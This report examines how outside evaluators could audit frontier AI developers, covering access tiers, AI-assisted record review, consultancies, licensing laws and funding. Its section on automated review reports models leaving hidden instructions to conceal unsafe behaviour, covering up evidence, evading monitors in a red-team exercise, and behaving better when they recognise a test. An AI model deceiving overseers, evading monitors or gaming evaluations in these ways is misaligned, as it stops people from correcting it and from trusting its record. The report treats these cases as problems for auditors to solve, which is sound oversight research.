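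Redwood argues that current tests of what models can do don't strongly support reliability claims. Neither do auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. This makes audits harder to shorten, because an audit of four claims also has to spend time assessing the reliability of each check.

### Matching depth to the evaluator and the risk

Anthropic's system of three access tiers, which Reuters described in October 2026, gives different evaluators different amounts of access.

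| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in talks with Hugging Face. Reuters did not give a tier for either.

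Lower tiers save work for both sides. A group answering one question doesn't need desks at the company or staff who are cut off from their colleagues. SecureBio has perhaps one to three people assessing developers, so it couldn't supply a team like METR's, but it can review a chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic also spends less time supervising a group that sees less.

Access can also vary within a tier. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason.

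The tiers seem to depend on how much Anthropic trusts an evaluator, and to have little to do with how serious a risk is. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters affected the company's judgement about chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is reviewing that part of the risk report but is in the lowest tier.

According to Infobae, Anthropic lists the freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the things an evaluator needs. Tier 1 doesn't offer that. Anthropic may well move SecureBio up after the current review. If it doesn't, evaluators will be least free to publish about the area where Anthropic has already found a serious mistake.

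Evaluation groups could also audit some companies in less depth, for instance by keeping teams of six at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and teams of two at Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The smaller teams would check records and a few claims, and call for help if they found something worrying. This would take 12 fewer full-time assessors, but someone would have to decide which companies need less attention, and the evidence is weakest for the companies that outsiders have examined least. METR's first Frontier Risk Report didn't cover xAI, for example, so there is little basis for calling the company low-risk.

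### Sharing results and tools

Auditors can save time by relying on tests that others have run, if they know how those tests were done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed available, but all three had gaps.

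*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, has a similar checklist for evaluators. It covers who they were, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) sets out principles for the same purpose, partly to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, covers conditions for outside evaluations, such as independence and access. If developers accepted it as a starting point, evaluators could spend less time negotiating those terms with each company.

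Better reporting would probably save a modest amount of work. The earlier estimate for a compliance audit included five person-days to check each release's transparency report. If standard reports cut that to three, an audit of Anthropic would shrink from 175 person-days to 153, about 13%, and an audit of a company with four releases a year would shrink by about 6%.

An evaluator can also review a developer's methods without repeating the tests. METR says it did this in October 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response. Such a review can find a badly designed test quickly, but it can't show that the developer ran the tests properly.

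METR has also open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. A new group could save months of engineering by starting with Hawk, but its staff would still have to arrange access to each model and investigate suspicious results.

Reusing results also has limits. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Applying last spring's result to this autumn's model is therefore risky, especially if companies use the new model for different work.

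### Having AI models read the records

AI models can read far more than people can, and auditors already need this help. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would take one person weeks. If they averaged about 500 tokens each, an AI model could read them all for about $28 at the $0.80 per million tokens AISI paid to run Claude Opus 4.6.

The problem with giving the reading to AI agents is the quality of their work. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the output of their AI agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. Without a measured error rate, an auditor can't know how much of the reading to give them.

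Auditors could estimate how many problems AI agents miss by checking a sample themselves. Suppose that the agents read 70,000 messages, flag 1,000 and clear the rest. People read the flagged messages and a random 300 of the cleared ones. If they find no problems in those 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared messages contain one, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked. The sample takes five hours at a minute per message, but up to about 690 of the 69,000 cleared messages could still contain problems. Checking 3,000 would take about 50 hours and, if people again found no problems, reduce that limit to about 69 messages.

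Sampling works well for common problems but badly for rare ones, which may be the most serious. It also relies on a person being able to recognise a problem in a single message, which won't be possible if agents have spread a plan over hundreds of messages.

METR found a similar divide in what AI agents can do. When their progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An auditor could reasonably have an agent match each commitment in a safety framework to the records that support it, because a person can check each match quickly. Agents are less suited to deciding whether a company's explanation is misleading, because that takes strategic judgement.

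The bigger worry is that the AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model under review, or come from the same company. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News. If an auditor used a later OpenAI model to read records containing those instructions, it might be one of the models they were written for.

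Using another company's model would avoid this but could expose one developer's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the developer's own computers would keep the records private, but it might analyze them less accurately. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they may miss some of the same things.

The records may be incomplete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. In METR's exercise at Anthropic in March, a researcher playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. So automated review is much more useful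 when models write down what they are planning.

Automated review can't fix a test that the model has recognised, because a model that knows it is being tested can behave better and leave a clean record. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they increased it.

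An AI reviewer can flag such cases if the model mentions its suspicion. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark all did, according to Apollo Research (2026). Apollo expects more capable models to hide their suspicion better, and faster review won't detect it if the model never writes it down.

### How many people this would save

The staffing formula gives a rough estimate of how much these methods could save together. The table starts from the earlier total for standing teams of six and separate release tests, with 80% of staff time spent on assessment, and applies the changes one after another.

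| Change | Total staff for six developers |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 53 |
| Test only half of the releases | 49 |
| Cut each release test from ten staff-weeks to seven | 48 |
| Keep two people instead of six at three of the developers | 33 |

The cut to seven staff-weeks is a guess at what shared tools and automated reading might save. Even if release tests took no time at all, the total would fall only from 33 to 30.

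Thirty-three staff would include about 26 assessors, and the five evaluation groups seem to have 18 to 32 now. Those groups' assessors could do the work only if nearly all of them had the right skills and gave up their other assessments. A group with as many other employees as METR would need about 56 people in all.

The formula leaves out the time AI could save the standing teams. If AI saved each member one day a week, a team of six would gain 276 days a year. That is enough to test two or three more claims at the depth Apollo plans for OpenAI, which may be better than making the team smaller.

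## Other auditors and who would pay them

Consultancies, commercial testing companies and government institutes employ far more people than the five evaluation groups, and they could take over most of the record checks and routine tests. With their help, auditing six developers might take only about 12 specialists from groups like METR and Apollo, instead of 36. Developers can easily afford the audits, but it is harder to arrange the payments so that a developer can't influence what its auditor reports.

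### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic turned first to Accenture, a consultancy with more than 700,000 employees. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, it announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Faculty was a London company with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026. According to Anthropic, Faculty will test models and their safeguards, red-team the models (deliberately try to make them misbehave) and assess their alignment.

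Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Their combined $400 million a year would be enough for 1,000 people at $400,000 each, while standing teams at six developers would need only 45 people. The companies will probably add far fewer than 1,000 evaluators, because the money may also pay for tools and computing. Neither has published a breakdown.

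Testing safeguards is the easiest of Faculty's jobs for a newcomer to learn, because a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has found a problem, whatever her background. Assessing alignment is harder, since a good result might only mean that the model recognised the test. Groups like Apollo have done much of the work on detecting this.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic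 that will train about 30,000 Accenture staff, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. The two companies also launched a joint product that helps companies put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the centre of their software development, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt Accenture's own sales.

Accenture's size is the best argument in its favor. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion over five years, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue, and Anthropic couldn't do it much harm by cancelling the contract. A group of 40 people that got half its income from one developer would have far more to lose. But the people who run a client's account may care about it much more than the firm does. Enron supplied less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue but a large part of its Houston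 office's, and Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

### Vals AI, Irregular and Goodfire

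Vals AI is the clearest case of a testing company that grew quickly. It started in 2024, more than tripled its staff in 2026, and raised $40 million that year in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Inc. Russia, it planned to hire 10 to 15 more people after the round. At $400,000 a person each year, $40 million would pay 30 people for more than three years. Vals also has revenue, which grew eightfold from 2025.

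Vals keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on the answers. It mostly tests whether models can do complex work in law, finance and software, though it also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity. It could probably run standard tests on every release, which would cover a good part of the work that the 6.5 release-test assessors would otherwise do.

Developers pay Vals to test their models. Its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison works for commercial tests, because a developer wants a high score and so has good reason to help the tester get the best out of the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score. If the tester gave the model too little computing or too few attempts, the score would be low and the developer would have no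 reason to complain. Vals's success in commercial testing is therefore weak evidence that it would do well at safety testing if developers were still paying.

Irregular is a security company that raised $80 million in 2025. It has tested how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can carry out cyberattacks, so it could take on that part of a release test and perhaps check how well a developer protects its models from theft. It would still need help to judge whether a model was scheming.

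Goodfire has rarer skills, since few organisations can examine what happens inside a model, but independence is a bigger problem for it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it. Goodfire could still supply tools to an auditor without such ties.

### Government institutes

Britain's AISI is the largest government institute that tests frontier models. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year, roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024. It also had more than 100 technical staff, at least three times as many people as the five groups have assessing developers. AISI works with the security services, so it can test for weapons risks that depend on secret information. But it relies on agreements with developers and can't force them to hand over models or records.

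The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, about equal to METR's budget that year. CAISI has tested models for cyber and biological risks and published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which private auditors have little commercial reason to fund.

The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on policy, research funding and the rest of the AI Act. It has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. It buys some of its technical expertise from outside, including METR's advice on loss-of-control risks, so if it audited more companies it would compete for the same specialists.

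These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and the institutes may be larger now. Even at its size then, AISI alone had enough technical staff to fill six standing teams of six and have about 64 people left. It would need a reason to spend that much staff time on American companies, and the companies would have to let a foreign government's staff work inside their offices.

### Which tasks to hand over

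Stein and colleagues, who estimated that AI auditing might need hundreds of public staff, also recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They recommended that private auditors, under public oversight, do governance and security audits and tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. Private firms already do governance and security audits in other industries, so they have procedures and trained people.

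As of late 2026, METR, a private nonprofit, has the deepest known access to a frontier developer, while AISI, a government body, has sometimes had only days with a model.

| Who | Work they could take over | Work that still needs specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, accounting firms | Comparing records with commitments, governance audits | Judging whether a company's safety argument is sound |
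| Vals AI | Standard tests at each release | Investigating cheating or signs that a model recognised the test |
| Irregular | Cyberattack tests, security audits | Tests for scheming |
| Goodfire | Tools for examining a model's internals | Everything about the company's own procedures |
| AISI, CAISI | Weapons tests that use secret information, checks on private auditors' work | Long investigations of training and monitoring |

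These organisations could easily do all the annual compliance audits that Illinois will require, which need only three to eight assessors. Standing teams are a better test of their capacity. If each developer had a team of six, with two specialists from a group like METR and four people from a consultancy, six developers would need 12 specialists and 12 developers would need 24. METR already has 8 to 14 assessors.

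The two specialists would also have to supervise the other four. If each newcomer took up one day of a specialist's time a week, supervision would use four of the ten specialist days, so the team would do noticeably less expert work than six specialists would. Supervision should take less time as the newcomers learn, provided the consultancy doesn't move them to another client.

### Licensing auditors in California

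A developer that wants to hire a new kind of auditor, or a regulator that has to accept the auditor's report, needs a way to judge whether that auditor is competent. Lawmakers' main answer is the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that a government approves to check AI systems or companies. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that set up this kind of approval.

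The first, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029. This means an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor tells the state's Government Operations Agency which laws it audits against, what certifications it holds and what written procedure it follows. These requirements include no test of the auditor's competence. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

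Registered auditors may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at that company in the past 12 months. Under these rules, Apollo probably couldn't audit a developer's monitoring if the developer used Apollo's product, Watcher. Accenture's independence as an auditor of Anthropic would also be open to challenge because the two companies do business together. Certified public accountants automatically meet some of the independence and reporting requirements, which gives accounting firms an advantage.

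METR would probably need to register if it checked whether Anthropic had followed SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks. It probably wouldn't need to register to test what a model can do, because that doesn't assess a company's legal compliance.

SB 813 adds the second, voluntary tier. To become an IVO, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. An IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and any funding that bears on its independence. The agency must also let companies reuse audits that met similar requirements, after checking for gaps, which could save auditors some repeated work.

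Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that impact assessments and risk management would let companies use AI responsibly without the problems of third-party audits. It welcomed amendments of 24 August clarifying that developers need not hire an IVO. The legislature also weakened the main incentive to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model that caused harm. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The early draft would have greatly increased demand for audits, including easy ones.

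Newsom then signed an order on 18 September that speeds up the work. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The register should open the same year, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order also asked experts to advise by mid-November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having the IVOs verify safety frameworks.

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but won't license the auditors. California will have a list of approved auditors that developers don't have to use. The Illinois act requires that auditors be independent and experienced and get access to all the materials they need, according to DLA Piper (2026). A developer could satisfy Illinois by choosing an auditor from California's list, if California has approved any by then. The right to see materials may matter more than the list to evaluators who now have to negotiate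 access.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would combine compulsory audits with licences. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It contains different checks for two sizes of company, and both checks would apply only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing.

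A "large" developer (more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need experience with people who know frontier model safety, but not a licence. A "very large" developer (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years) would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough.

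The July bill lets ordinary auditors compare records with commitments and leaves the harder question to the specialists, which is a sensible way to use scarce people. In a draft released before the bill, IVOs did both jobs, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

1. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, an Under Secretary of Commerce writes rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and minimum requirements for an assessment.
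2. An organisation applies with a plan. It describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them, which subcontractors it will use, and its staff's qualifications.
3. The Under Secretary licenses the organisation after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
4. The IVO assesses the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds.
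5. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that materially harms its work, or lets its methods become obsolete.

An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. This would give auditors a strong reason to report flaws in writing. It may also encourage them to list every flaw they can imagine, which would protect them without telling the developer which ones matter.

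The rule on obsolete methods would be demanding because new models can make a set of tests obsolete within months. An IVO that relied on a fixed set could risk losing its licence every year. A small group might well subcontract for a larger IVO instead of holding a licence itself.

The standard is also odd for an auditor to apply. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. METR and Apollo study risks. Neither has a method for estimating a model's benefits to medicine or the economy, and a developer could always offer a high estimate of them.

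Supporters of the bill expect competition to solve the capacity problem. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, wants a competitive market in which verifiers improve their methods and the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case and adds that private specialists have more capacity than the Department of Commerce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough IVOs, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk.

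OpenAI supports the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts, with an audit before each release of a covered model. Her proposal would require many more auditors in busy months than a yearly audit would.

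### Four ways to pay

| Source of money | Example | Amount | Stability | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Depends on donors' interest | Donors' own ties to developers |
| The audited company | Accenture at Anthropic | At least $1 billion expected from Anthropic over five years | Depends on the client, unless a law requires the audit | The client chooses its auditor and can replace it |
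| Pooled industry money | None in AI yet | About $20 million a year would cover six standing teams and computing | Good if the law makes developers pay | Developers' influence over the fund |
| Government | AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Depends on political priorities | Political pressure |

Donations have allowed METR to avoid taking payment from developers, but critics still question its independence. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR thanks a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. Having many donors limits the influence of any one of them, but it does less to protect METR if they all lose interest at once.

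Funding from the audited companies can grow fastest, because the developers have the money and need the report. The FRONTIER Act would allow it under the same ban on financial interests as Illinois. But a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire another the next year. The market has only five to ten clients, so losing one could cost a specialist auditor a tenth or more of its income.

Anthropic says that in the long term money should come from pooled or government sources. Until then it will work with different evaluators under different arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It pays Accenture directly, while METR uses its own money. Both will report on Anthropic, so if they examined some of the same questions, readers could make a rough comparison and see whether Accenture was more lenient.

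A pooled fund would not have to cost developers much. A levy of 0.1% on AI development spending would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each company that met the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold, slightly more than a standing team costs. Accounting has a precedent, since the American body that oversees auditors gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and investment brokers.

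The best evidence for pooling comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to one group of plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

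The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that pooling alone would work. The result may also be hard to repeat with AI, because two competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is scheming, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number.

Government funding would free an auditor from the developer's influence but expose it to the government's priorities. In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names as their governments shifted attention towards national security and, in the American case, competitiveness. An auditor funded by a government eager to win a race with China might feel pressure to find nothing that would slow AI development. Fees on developers, which cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, would make the auditor's funding steadier but wouldn't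 remove that pressure.

### Should the specialists stay small?

The best case for keeping METR and Apollo small is that every auditor can use the methods they develop. When a group of 40 writes a hard test, or works out how to check a company's claims about its monitors, it helps every audit that uses that work. If the group sent six people to each developer, it would soon have nobody left to write new tests. Larger firms can hire hundreds of people, manage schedules, carry insurance and defend themselves in court. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, which is hard to avoid if only two or three groups can do it.

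METR learned what to measure by doing assessments. If it only wrote methods for others, it might learn less about what happens inside developers. A consultant following METR's checklist would also be less likely than METR to notice a problem that isn't on it.

Larger firms might compete by being easy on their clients. A careless AI auditor may look exactly like a careful one for years, whereas a careless restaurant inspector's mistakes make diners ill within days. Until a catastrophe happened, developers couldn't tell which firm was better at preventing one, but they would know at once which was cheaper, faster and less critical. Licences help only if a regulator is willing to revoke them. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and regulators have since had good reason not to lose another. An AI regulator with three or four licensed IVOs would have the same reason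 not to revoke a licence.

Specialists could limit this by checking the larger firms' work, as the rechecks did in Gujarat. If consultancies tested 11 claims a year at each of six developers, and specialists repeated one test in ten without saying in advance which, the specialists would recheck about seven claims a year. At 110 working days per claim, that would take a little over three staff-years. METR could spare that many people now. It would also need the same access as the firm it was checking, so the developer would have to let in a second team to look for errors in the developer's favour that the first team had missed.
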